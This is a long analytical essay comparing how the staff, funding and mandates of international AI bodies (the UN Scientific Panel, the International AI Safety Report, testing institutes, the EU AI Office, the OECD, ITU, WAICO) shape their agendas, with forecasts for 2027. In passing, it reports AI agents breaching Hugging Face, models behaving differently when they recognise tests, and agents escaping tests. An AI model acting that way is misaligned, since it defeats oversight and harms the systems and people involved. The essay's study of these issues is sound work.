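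In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Earlier that year, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The British minister for AI described the network's mission as making trust the foundation of progress, which is closer to an argument for adopting AI than a warning about catastrophe.

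The work seems to have changed less than the name. Members later met in Seoul to continue writing down good evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Measuring what a model can do is useful both to someone worried about bioweapons and to someone buying software for a hospital. A neutral name may therefore let the testers keep working with governments that dislike talk of catastrophe, but newcomers may take the name literally and treat danger as one of many things to measure.

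The pool of people for this work is small. Canada's institute sits inside the industry ministry and relies on three national research institutes, including Mila, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Mila supplies people to the Safety Report and research to Canada's institute, which is a member of the testing network. The report and the network may agree about risk partly because they draw on the same colleagues.

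### Regulators in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office has powers that the other bodies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can examine general-purpose models and demand information from the companies that develop them. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU budget funds the office.

When the European Commission set out the structure of its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy officials. The office's units cover AI safety, regulation, innovation, research and "AI for societal good". The same office therefore deals with both developers' obligations and European industry's need for computing power.

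The Commission recruited many of the technology specialists as contract agents, usually on fixed terms, while its permanent officials tend to be generalists. This could matter when a company disputes a test result, because five years later the engineer who ran the test may be working for that company, while the lawyers handling the case will still be at the Commission.

Outside experts supplied much of the technical content of the office's first major product, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models. The office's staff organised the process and negotiated with companies. A body can therefore address frontier risk in detail even if most of its own officials don't specialise in it, provided the law requires it to and it can bring in outside specialists.

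### The OECD and an earlier "climate panel for AI"

The Global Partnership on AI began as a proposal for a scientific panel, but governments staffed it as a different kind of body. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States resisted at first. The partnership started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, a small secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and support centres in Montreal and Paris.

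Its first working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Experts in these groups ran projects and wrote reports, but they did not regularly assess the science as climate scientists do. None of the groups focused mainly on catastrophic risk, though few governments were asking for that in 2020.

In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI merged its work with the OECD's under one name. Member countries' dues and voluntary contributions pay for the OECD's staff, many of whom are economists and policy analysts. They are used to comparing countries, so on AI they typically produce databases of national policies, definitions and indicators. This work suits members that want to learn from one another, but it is poorly suited to cases where a laboratory has just built a model that nobody else can examine.

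OECD staff can still contribute to work on frontier risk when asked a question they know how to answer. Bengio and colleagues used OECD research for their scenarios of how far AI capabilities might advance by 2030. The OECD publishes economic outlooks, so forecasting under uncertainty is ordinary work for its staff.

### Telecommunications officials and company executives

ITU has run the AI for Good summit since 2017. In July 2026 it added the AI for Good Global Commission, which has more than 40 members. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes the commission's task as widening access, building trust and narrowing digital divides. ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which ITU set up with UNESCO in 2010.

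Rwanda's president and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce chair the commission. Its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams. The Salesforce co-chair said the first meeting would cover AI infrastructure, health, education, food security, disaster response and "ensuring trust and safety". The American and Chinese governments did not join.

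An open letter objected that the commission had no members from civil society or universities. One signatory, a specialist in children's online safety, also sits on the UN Panel. The company heads and the governments of countries with little AI are both likely to want more people to use it, so an ITU official who puts access first will meet little resistance from either group. Critics of particular products are the most likely to object, but they are not on the commission.

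The technical work at the same summit fits what one would expect of telecommunications staff, who tend to look for missing connections and standards. The deputy director of ITU's standards bureau called international standards the most practical way to start cooperating on AI. ITU had adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025. At the summit it launched a project to build a testing system based on that standard, and two groups to work on new standards for AI in robots and for verifying the identity of AI agents.

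Standards work could still bring ITU into work on frontier risk. A rule for identifying agents would help banks decide whether to accept a payment and help investigators trace agents that had escaped a test. But ITU's members and participants decide who does this work. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the benchmarking effort and that the group on robots is also Chinese-led. The chair of an ITU cybersecurity group complained that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while China had planned its role.

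### China's new organisation

WAICO is the hardest to compare because its founders only signed the agreement in July 2026. Reports of the signing describe its purpose and membership but give no details of its staff. Chinese officials and researchers will probably be the easiest to recruit because the headquarters is in Shanghai, and host countries usually supply many of an organisation's junior and support staff.

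China has companies that build capable models and researchers who specialise in AI safety, some of whom have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. But a WAICO secretariat staffed by people from a foreign-aid agency or a cloud company would be better at exporting data centres than at finding out whether a model conceals its abilities. WAICO's vacancy notices will be a better early sign of its priorities than speeches about safe AI for all.

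| Body | Staff and their background | Who pays | What the work covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 14 in the secretariat, from a testing institute and Mila; 33 writers, mostly academics and AI-risk researchers | Britain | Capabilities, emerging risks and safeguards |
| Network of testing institutes | Members' own technical staff; Britain coordinates | Member governments | Methods for testing advanced AI |
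| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned: technologists, lawyers, economists and officials | EU budget | Enforcement, codes of practice, research and industrial policy |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Economists and policy analysts, with outside experts | Member dues and voluntary gifts | Policy data, indicators and projects on responsible use |
| AI for Good | ITU's telecommunications and standards staff | ITU and summit sponsors | Access, infrastructure, applications and standards |
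| WAICO | No details in reports of the signing | No details in reports of the signing | Cooperation and sharing of AI, with some reference to safety |

### Two reports with the same chair

Bengio is involved in both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, and two of the Safety Report's 24 senior advisers also sit on the Panel. The two bodies published reports five months apart, and the overlap in people makes them the best available pair for judging the effect of other differences, including staff.

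The Safety Report's three main chapters take up about 130 pages and cover what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. The Panel's main text is about 36 pages long, with eight findings followed by seven chapters on particular subjects. The page counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the starting pages in each table of contents.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
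|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and where they are heading | 28 pages, including 12 on the period to 2030 | 4 pages, plus the first finding |
| Uses in science, health, education and farming | No section | 2 pages, plus a finding on what makes AI useful |
| Concentration, language gaps and the AI divide | No section | Three findings, about 5 pages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages | No section |
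| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | Part of 3 pages on security, systems and the environment |
| Loss of control | 8 pages | Part of a finding on AI agents |
| Jobs and the economy | 5 pages | 1 page |
| Rights, democracy, culture and children | No section, though 7 pages on human autonomy and 7 on manipulation overlap | 5 pages, plus two findings |
| Safeguards and risk management | 50 pages | 3 pages |

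The two reports overlap somewhat despite their different headings. The Panel's experts discuss dangerous knowledge and safeguards under several headings, and the Safety Report describes uneven adoption. But a minister who read only one of the reports would come away with a different list of problems depending on which one it was.

The Safety Report also gives more space to misuse than to loss of control. Its sections on malicious use run to 26 pages, while those on malfunctions, which include loss of control, run to 13. Frontier risk is therefore broader in practice than the debate about loss of control might suggest, and it includes fraud and fake images that already affect people in every country.

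### How much the staff can explain

The Panel's report and the Safety Report cover different subjects mostly because their instructions differed. The General Assembly asked the Panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, while the Safety Report grew out of a summit on frontier AI safety. A Panel report without a section on benefits would have broken the Panel's mandate, regardless of who drafted it.

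The Safety Report's history also counts against explaining its agenda simply by its staff. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second dropped these subjects and concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio chaired both editions, and the same institute hosted the secretariat. In the foreword, Bengio says that wide consultation led to the change and that the narrower scope would complement the UN Panel.

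That division of labour was deliberate, so the missing chapter on privacy does not show that security testers failed to notice privacy. Still, somebody had to decide which half to keep, and a report based at UNESCO would hardly have kept biological weapons and left ethics to somebody else. The institute's expertise made the choice look natural, even if it was the chair who decided.

The UN Panel has not kept to the division, since its September brief on loss of control was clearly within the Safety Report's new scope. The Panel's experts were evidently unwilling to leave the year's most alarming subject to a British-run report, and Bengio presumably had a part in that decision.

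Working conditions account for much of the difference in depth. The Panel had three months and needed broad agreement among 40 people. The Safety Report's final contract with Mila ran from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, according to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025). The report's writers had also already produced one edition. A team with ten months and a budget for specialists can write 50 pages on safeguards. The Panel's three pages may reflect a lack of time more than a lack of interest.

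The shared chair is more useful for explaining similarities. Both executive summaries describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. Both also warn that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. At the AI summit in India in February, Bengio named autonomous agents as the most important change since the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Five months later, one of the Panel's eight findings was about agents.

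AI agents were widely discussed by then, so the finding about them would probably have appeared under another chair. The phrase "evidence dilemma" is more distinctive, and Bengio could have brought it to the Panel, but other members or the drafters might have read it in the earlier report.

Bengio and a senior adviser also told the audience in India that something was missing between the science and the law, and suggested that scientists could set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing one. In July, Bengio declined to recommend an international body to examine new models. That is consistent with the suggestion, but listing options leaves more room for drafting. The task would suit an ambitious secretariat, because whoever compiles the list decides which options governments will compare.

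The Panel's broader membership probably limited how much its chairs could carry over. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, though several work at universities elsewhere. Its other co-chair is a journalist. The Panel's chairs had to work with the people the General Assembly appointed, while the Safety Report's chair could choose each writer.

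Staff and hired writers probably have the most influence on which remedies the reports discuss. The mandates required each body to discuss governance without specifying which kind. The Safety Report's long final chapter covers company safety frameworks, technical safeguards, monitoring and open-weight models, which testing institutes and AI-risk researchers work on every day. The Panel's experts put more weight on skills, infrastructure, data and national institutions, which are familiar to UN agencies.

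It is hard to judge the secretariat's influence more precisely without drafts or a change of personnel. A third edition of the Safety Report under another chair with the same secretariat would help, as would moving the secretariat away from the testing institute. Politicians can also frame the report to suit themselves. India's minister titled a foreword to it "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and linked safety to fair access to computing power and data, although the report has no section on access.

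### The British dispute over overlapping roles

Reliance on one respected scientist, Bengio, has caused an argument in Britain about who checks for conflicts of interest. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) notes that Bengio chaired the Safety Report, joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund, and leads a project the fund supports. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of misconduct, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and none is known to have looked at how the roles affect one another.

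In its notice for the £720,000 contract with Mila, the British government gave "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair" as a reason for not inviting competition. Mila had already received a £200,000 contract for the first report. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, records that officials considered Mila the only possible supplier. The government has also announced that Bengio is a member of the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute. The institute lists a project at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, among 60 successful applications.

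Members of the House of Lords have asked the government about both arrangements. On the Mila contract, a minister answered that the law required officials only to confirm that they had assessed conflicts of interest, and that they had done so. The contract notice records such an assessment but not what it covered. The minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary.

Asked a further question about the Alignment Project in October 2026, the government replied that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the advisory board had no role in choosing individual grants. The grant is about 2.6 per cent of the £27 million fund and goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. Kahl notes that the government did not answer the part of the question about declarations of interest and whether members withdraw from decisions that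 affect them.

The institute's account of the selection supports the government's answer. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, so LawZero had to get through a competitive process. It is less clear whether the advisers had a say in the fund's priorities beforehand. The government has said that they guide the fund's direction and research focus, but it announced the advisory board on the day it published the first call for proposals. The advisers may have had no influence on that call, or may have seen it in draft.

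A person who holds several posts can skew the agenda even without favouring one laboratory. A leading scientist may sincerely believe that losing control of AI is the most important danger and that a particular kind of research could prevent it. If that scientist chairs the main report on the danger and advises a fund for the research, governments may hear the same judgement several times and mistake it for independent agreement. Someone who held several posts in digital development could have the same effect on the access agenda.

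The British approach has a reasonable defence. Few people have Bengio's standing, governments want advisers who still do research, and a rule against any overlap would exclude many of the best candidates. The Alignment Project's other backers also have interests. According to the AI Security Institute, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which are more obvious sources of commercial pressure on the fund than a scientist at a non-profit.

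In September 2026 Britain's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) how the chair of ARIA, a public research agency, could stay in office while taking a senior role at Anthropic. The chair resigned two days later but agreed to stay until November. McDonald (2026), the minister for science, said in a public reply that the chair had to withdraw from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and that ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company in that period.

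The ARIA case was more serious, because the agency's chair was joining a company that could profit from its decisions. But the reply shows that the government can publish recusal terms without revealing anything confidential. It could do the same for the Alignment Project's advisers.

Kahl considers the UN Panel a better model because officials assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on recusal where necessary. The Panel's critics object that the public cannot see those declarations either.

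The dispute may also affect who chairs the next Safety Report. Kahl found no renewal of Bengio's term as chair after 31 March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government still described itself as the report's secretariat in a parliamentary answer after the India summit.

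## What the research predicts about AI bodies

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report had different staff and published different reports, but governments had also given them different instructions. Research on older organisations still supports a fairly definite prediction about AI bodies, which depends on three premises:

1. Staff influence an agenda where governments leave them discretion.
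2. UN staff who work on AI come mostly from digital policy, development, human rights and culture, and they tend to notice the problems that their earlier work taught them to notice.
3. Their contracts and promotions depend on what members and donors will pay for, which at the UN is more likely to be training than tests of frontier models.

If all three hold, UN bodies will lean towards development and access, while bodies hosted by an AI safety institute will lean towards frontier risk because their staff test advanced models.

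A body "leans" when its agenda differs from the one it would have had with other staff. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the actual agenda can mislead observers about the staff's influence. The agenda-setter model's scale runs from 0 (only access) to 100 (only frontier risk). Suppose governments' instructions would put a body at 45, its staff pull it down by 10, and a serious incident pushes it up by 30. The agenda ends at 65, and an outsider might conclude that the staff care most about frontier risk, although they pulled toward access.

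### How much room UN staff have

The Panel's 40 experts seem to have kept more control over their July report than one would expect of such a large and busy group. Bengio described their working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The experts settled the report's structure and chose the themes of seven working groups. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteers from the groups formed a small editorial team, which met weekly and made the urgent decisions about the text.

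Officials usually gain influence by settling outlines and merging drafts, so Bengio's account weakens the case that staff decided the report's priorities. But he had a reason to stress the experts' independence in front of governments, and he did not explain what the nine UN rapporteurs had done.

Staff have more room to shape other parts of the UN's AI work. They help to plan the Global Dialogue's two-day programme, design the funds and networks that the Secretary-General announces, and write the job adverts. The prediction should therefore be most accurate for UN programmes and least accurate for the Panel's texts.

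### What UN staff bring with them

The Panel's July staff list, which included nobody from an AI safety institute, supports the premise about backgrounds, as does a longer record of UN documents. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) draws on a study of what UN bodies have written about AI governance since 2019. McNeil found that they consistently treated AI adoption as a condition for development, and favoured private investment, cross-border data flows and training in emerging markets. They assumed that countries should take part in the AI economy and discussed how more of them could.

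A former UN Development Programme official makes a related complaint in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*. He argues that all the UN's substantive work on AI concerns the "demand side", where people receive the technology, and that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine what AI laboratories are building.

Both pieces are opinion articles advocating change at the UN. The documents are also an imperfect guide to what staff think, because governments negotiated some of them. The pattern is older than ODET, so it could reflect either a lasting habit among officials or the lasting wishes of member states. The former official spent three decades in development work, yet he argues for closer attention to frontier laboratories. A person's background makes some views more likely, but many individuals will hold different ones.

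### Does the money favour access?

The premise about careers is the weakest of the three. There is reasonable evidence that staff follow their funders' interests, but much less that the funders of the UN's AI work prefer access.

The gifts so far are not clear evidence either way. When the Assembly appointed the experts, Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch. The experts worked out the scope of their report at that meeting, in Madrid in April, and in June Bengio asked governments to keep funding more like it. A government can pay for such a meeting without choosing what the scientists discuss, and the same scientists later wrote the brief on loss of control.

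A government worried about frontier risk could pay for three model testers at ODET next month. Because the office has only six regular posts, the testers would probably outweigh any habits the existing staff brought with them. The premise therefore supports a prediction that UN staff will work on what donors fund, but predicting which topics those will be requires looking at the donations.

### Why the first brief was about loss of control

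The Panel's first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is the hardest case for the argument. Before the summer, people in and around the Panel had talked about other subjects. Before the Assembly had appointed the experts, a UN official mentioned labour markets and sustainable development as possible topics, according to an automated summary by Citizen Portal. In June the EU suggested nine topics, including children, education, labour markets, cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state actors. Ressa said at the July launch that the experts had discussed a brief on children, according to the UN transcript.

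The official's two examples are what one would expect from UN staff, but a passing answer to reporters is weak evidence, and the Panel then wrote about something else.

The breach is the most obvious explanation. The experts could draw on disclosures from both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio stressed that this was evidence from "a real system, not a laboratory".

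The breach explains the timing and broad subject of what the Panel wrote, but not its emphasis. The Panel could have written mainly about cybersecurity, which was on the EU's list, or about a company's negligence, as its critics wanted. It chose instead to stress the goals that agents can acquire in training.

Bengio is the most likely source of the change between July and September. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, two days after the brief appeared, he told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and called for the licensing of frontier AI. His remarks went much further than the brief and included a policy recommendation, which the Panel does not make. But Bengio was already co-chair in July, when the Panel published more findings on access than on frontier risk, so his presence alone cannot explain the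 change.

No government approves the Panel's texts, but the same difficulty applies here, because this was true of both documents. The lack of an approval step made the brief possible, since a government that disliked the subject had no formal way to delay it, but it did not make the experts choose that subject.

Besides the breach, the other change by September was the format. Briefs get lighter checks, as Oweke notes, so this one may have needed less of the compromise that shaped the July report. That would have given more influence to members who already worried about loss of control. The best explanation is probably that the breach determined the subject, the format allowed the brief to be produced quickly, and Bengio and like-minded experts were responsible for the emphasis.

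UN officials of any background may also have welcomed the brief, because its timing put the UN's scientists at the centre of the year's biggest AI story. An official who wants the UN to matter could easily put that ahead of a preference for skills projects.

The brief therefore refutes the simple claim that anything a UN body produces will lean towards access. It could still be true that UN work leans that way where staff make the decisions. But no evidence could count against this narrower claim if researchers attributed every document on frontier risk to the experts and every training scheme to the staff. To test it, they have to say beforehand which decisions staff control.

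### Do governments' demands explain everything?

A sceptic might argue that staff aren't needed to explain why the UN leans towards access, because most of its members ask it to.

The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, holds 69 per cent of the votes in the UN General Assembly. At the Global Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Iraq spoke for the bloc and said the Dialogue should reduce disparities in AI infrastructure and skills. China warned that AI governance might become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Both statements appear in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The following February, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

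In June 2026 the bloc asked the co-chairs how the Panel would help ensure fair access to technology and infrastructure, and how countries could finance it and overcome intellectual property barriers. The Arab Group wanted fair access to computing resources and data, and insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy.

Officials under this much pressure would hardly need a development background to put access first. But the pressure did not determine everything. The bloc asked whether the July report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the experts made none. None of the four groups of countries that opened the June discussion asked for a brief on loss of control, though individual governments may have done so later or in writing.

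Some governments do want the UN to deal with frontier risk. France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to call the meeting on loss of control, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke alongside Bengio. France's plans may have influenced the date of the brief. CSIS notes that other countries had repeatedly raised existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) a year earlier.

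The United States is harder to reconcile with the view that the most powerful states control the agenda. In September 2025 the head of the White House science office rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The following February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the Panel's experts, with 117 in favour. American officials called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". If the United States had decided the matter, there would have been no Panel and no brief on loss of control.

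American resistance still indirectly favours work on access over work on frontier risk. The same White House official wanted to help partner countries build their own AI systems on American infrastructure, and Microsoft and Meta attended the Dialogue's launch although their government stayed away. Few people in Washington would object to a UN scheme that brought American chips to Nairobi, but a great many would object to a UN office that inspected American laboratories.

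Staff backgrounds, the votes of developing countries and American tolerance are therefore all reasons to expect UN programmes to favour access to AI. If they do, that is weak evidence of staff influence, because it would probably have happened anyway.

Staff influence is easier to see in the form that access takes. The bloc asked about technology transfer and intellectual property. The July initiatives that Hickok and colleagues list instead offered a skills network and a fund, which were familiar to UN officials and acceptable to donors. Rich countries would probably have blocked anything on intellectual property, so the choice could also reflect what was politically possible. The fund is slightly better evidence of staff influence, because Guterres proposed it again after governments had shown little enthusiasm for one in 2024.

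Governments probably shape most of the UN's direction, while staff have more influence over particular projects. The same is largely true of the International AI Safety Report.

### A UN that moved into AI against American wishes

Liu found that organisations expand into a subject when their lead state starts to care about it. The UN looks like an exception, because it created new AI bodies although the United States opposed them under both Biden and Trump.

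The exception may be smaller than it looks. Liu's argument is about what managers do on their own initiative, whereas governments voted for the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments then provided little regular money and few posts for this large mandate. Liu measured hiring, so a count of regular posts might still show the UN behaving roughly as expected for an organisation whose lead state was hostile. Liu's data end too early to settle the question.

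Officials may also have stopped giving priority to what the United States wants. They gain little from pleasing a government that votes against their programme and pays its dues late. They have more to gain from the EU and the other donors that have paid for much of the work, and from developing countries, whose votes will matter when governments review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

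These patrons want different things. The EU's nine topics included both the malicious use of AI and its contribution to development. An office that depends on all of them would probably spread its work across many subjects, give access the largest share because of the votes, and drop any subject that had no donor.

The same logic gives managers a reason to be careful about frontier risk, the subject most likely to provoke American complaints about global governance. But if the US government came to want international work on loss of control, Liu's finding implies that UN managers would soon advertise jobs for people who understand the subject, without waiting for a resolution.

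### The case for each priority

Supporters of putting frontier risk first worry about time as well as irreversible damage. Bengio told journalists in July that AI was already writing most of the code for its successors, and that some people at AI companies thought it could match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years. He did not endorse that estimate, but said governments need policies that would still work if it turned out to be right. An institution that starts learning to test models in 2029 might be too late to help.

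They also have an argument for doing this work internationally. AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Each country that joined a shared system for reporting incidents would make it more useful to the others. The PassBlue essay also argues from fairness. The leading laboratories let British and American institutes test their models before release, so two governments get some assurance of safety and the other 191 have to trust them.

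The main objection is that the UN can do very little about frontier AI without the American and Chinese governments, and neither is keen to give outsiders access. The essay replies that international nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA was founded. The comparison is encouraging but too favorable, because inspectors can weigh uranium, while nobody has an equally reliable way to measure what a model might do.

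People who would put access first can point to existing benefits. Estonia told the Assembly in June that its public sector runs more than 200 AI applications, from citizen services to environmental monitoring. Caribbean countries described plans that so far exist only in a task force's report, such as early-warning dashboards and drones to assess disaster damage. A regional centre with shared data and trained staff could help there within a few years, and the UN has long experience with such projects.

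There is also a political argument that countries without models, computers or expertise have little say in the rules that others write. Bengio, who is concerned about frontier risk, said in July that countries had no real chance of managing this problem alone.

McNeil objects more to the means than to the aim. He argues that spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of the companies that dominate it are different goals. A country can build its own data centres with local firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A global fund that accepted computing power and training materials from those companies could deepen the dependence that the Panel warned about.

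The two priorities partly support each other. If rapid progress would widen the gap between countries, as Bengio argues, supporters of access have a reason to watch the frontier. In turn, testers in poorer countries could find failures that laboratories miss, especially in languages the laboratories rarely check.

The two priorities conflict more over rules. Requiring licenses for frontier models might protect people everywhere, but depending on which models governments included, it could also restrict the downloadable models that let poorer countries keep their data at home. Rapid adoption would leave more hospitals and ministries relying on systems whose safeguards the Panel considers inadequate.

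Much of the disagreement is over how fast AI will improve and what the UN could do about it. Someone who expects very rapid progress might still want the UN to concentrate on access, because the testing institutes are better placed to study dangerous models. The Safety Report's chair had roughly this division of labour in mind until the Panel itself wrote about loss of control. The arrangement is sensible if the institutes share what they learn with countries that have no institute, but they currently have little obligation to do so.

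### What to check in 2027

Several events in 2027 will show whether the prediction is any good. The odds below are rough judgements, not calculations.

| What to check | When | Expected result | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's first full annual report | Before the Global Dialogue, 3–4 May | At least as many main findings on access as on frontier risk | 65% |
| Panel's thematic briefs after the first | By the end of 2027 | At least half are mainly about subjects other than frontier risk | 70% |
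| AI jobs advertised by ODET, ITU and UNESCO | During 2027 | Fewer than one in five ask for experience of testing or controlling advanced models | 85% |
| Donations to the UN's AI programmes | Review of the Global Digital Compact, September | More for skills and access than for testing models or recording incidents | 85% |
| Next International AI Safety Report, if the AI Security Institute still hosts it | Publication | No main chapter on access | 85% |
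| Head of ODET | End of 2027 | Somebody from diplomacy, digital policy or development, not model testing | 90% |

The Panel's texts are mostly evidence of how much influence its experts have. CADE expects the first full report to inform the May meeting in New York, so the Panel has had far longer to write it than the July report. If access gets the most findings again, haste does not explain why it did in July. If the next brief is also about loss of control and there has been no new incident, Bengio's influence will look like a more important reason for the topic than the breach.

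The job adverts are a better test of staff influence because governments pay little attention to their content. Someone would have to classify each advert as safety or access work, based on the duties that take up most of the time. A result above one in three would be strong evidence against the prediction, unless a donor had asked for those posts.

The change of Secretary-General could be the most useful test, but by 4 December 2026 the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor to Guterres, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Guterres leaves on 31 December. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, and the General Assembly then appoints them.

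In the poll of 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour but two permanent members against her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, each had eight votes in favour, with one permanent member against Nusseibeh and two against Rodrigues Birkett. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the IAEA, had seven votes in favour and three permanent members against him. New candidates may still enter. Some diplomats expect one of the current under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker if the Council does not decide in time.

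If leaders bring their professional habits to a new job, Grynspan would be likely to emphasise development, and Grossi, whose agency inspects nuclear sites, would be the most likely to consider inspecting AI laboratories. This prediction deserves little weight, because a Secretary-General answers to every member state and owes the job to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which could have vetoed the appointment and may ask for senior posts in return.

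Appointments below the top will be more informative. The resolution governing the Panel and the Dialogue will probably stay the same until the September review. If a new head of ODET arrives in the spring and the office's job adverts and projects change noticeably over the summer, the mandate cannot be the reason. Researchers would still have to check whether the donors had changed too. A caretaker head would probably make few of these appointments, which would delay the test and might leave the July initiatives without anyone senior to raise money for them.

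## Staffing choices and what each would change

The odds for 2027 assume that the AI bodies keep recruiting much as they do now. Recruitment could change without a new resolution, because the General Assembly left the Panel's support to the Secretary-General. Older international bodies have tried most of the staffing options, some with poor results.

### Support units that a host country pays for

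The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) leaves much of its staff work to technical support units, small offices that each serve one working group. Each group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, says in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* that the developed-country co-chair is normally supposed to bring support for the unit. In its budget papers for 2026, the IPCC lists 12 contributing governments, including China, Malaysia and Pakistan as well as Germany and the United States.

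The units do more than logistics. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes an interview with a scientist who drew up an assessment's timetable, ran meetings, supported the chair and wrote part of the technical summary. One interview cannot show how common this is, but governments wanted to prevent this mixture of roles when they tried to confine UN staff to administrative work for the AI Panel.

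Politics in the host country can also disrupt a unit. The United States skipped the IPCC's meeting in China in early 2025, which put the future of the unit for the working group on cutting emissions in doubt. Skea said the IPCC had never faced a comparable situation. Malaysia, home of the group's other co-chair, was already supporting part of the unit, so the IPCC had some support to fall back on. The American co-chair kept the role even though the Trump administration had fired her from NASA, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

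Britain's hosting of the International AI Safety Report already works much like a support unit. If the UN Panel followed the IPCC's custom, Canada would be expected to pay for the support unit, because the Panel's co-chair from a developed country is Canadian. The obvious host would be Mila, which already employs the Safety Report's writers. Hosting the unit there would strengthen work on frontier risk, but it would also add to the dependence on one circle of researchers, a dependence Kahl criticises.

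Two smaller units would be better. A testing institute could support the experts who assess capabilities and risks, and a university in Kenya or India could support those who study uses, languages and access. Each unit would probably favour the subjects its host knows, but neither would control the whole report. However, the Panel would have to find two reliable hosts and merge two sets of drafts.

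### Specialists on loan from safety institutes

A safety institute could lend ODET a model tester for a year and keep paying the salary. The UN would get someone with recent experience of the most advanced systems at almost no cost. The UN relied on similar loans of staff in the 1990s, when peacekeeping grew faster than the budget for managing it, but governments eventually made it phase out the practice.

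The dispute was about "type II" gratis personnel, a category that excluded interns, junior officers and technical cooperation experts. In a report that the United Nations (1997) summarised for the press, the Secretary-General proposed 11 guidelines on matters such as selection, length of service and accountability. He also asked governments to reaffirm that they should collectively provide the staff for the programmes they approve.

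The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, defended the staff loans. According to the United Nations record, it argued that they met specific needs and that several Assembly resolutions had encouraged them. The Group of 77 and China considered the system a threat to the UN's international character. Their spokesman complained that some of the countries pressing hardest for cuts in the UN's resources also supported the use of free staff (United Nations, 1997).

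Some rich countries were also uneasy. According to the United Nations minutes of the next meeting, Japan's delegate noted that the practice had expanded and asked how it was affecting the geographical and gender balance of the staff.

In September 1997 the Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out most of these loans and to report every quarter on any he accepted. According to the United Nations library's summary of the resolution, people on loan had to meet the Charter's standards of independence and competence, and geography had to be considered in choosing them. The two exceptions, according to the United Nations (1997) press account, were for people with expertise the UN did not have and people who gave urgent help with a new or expanded mandate until governments approved the money.

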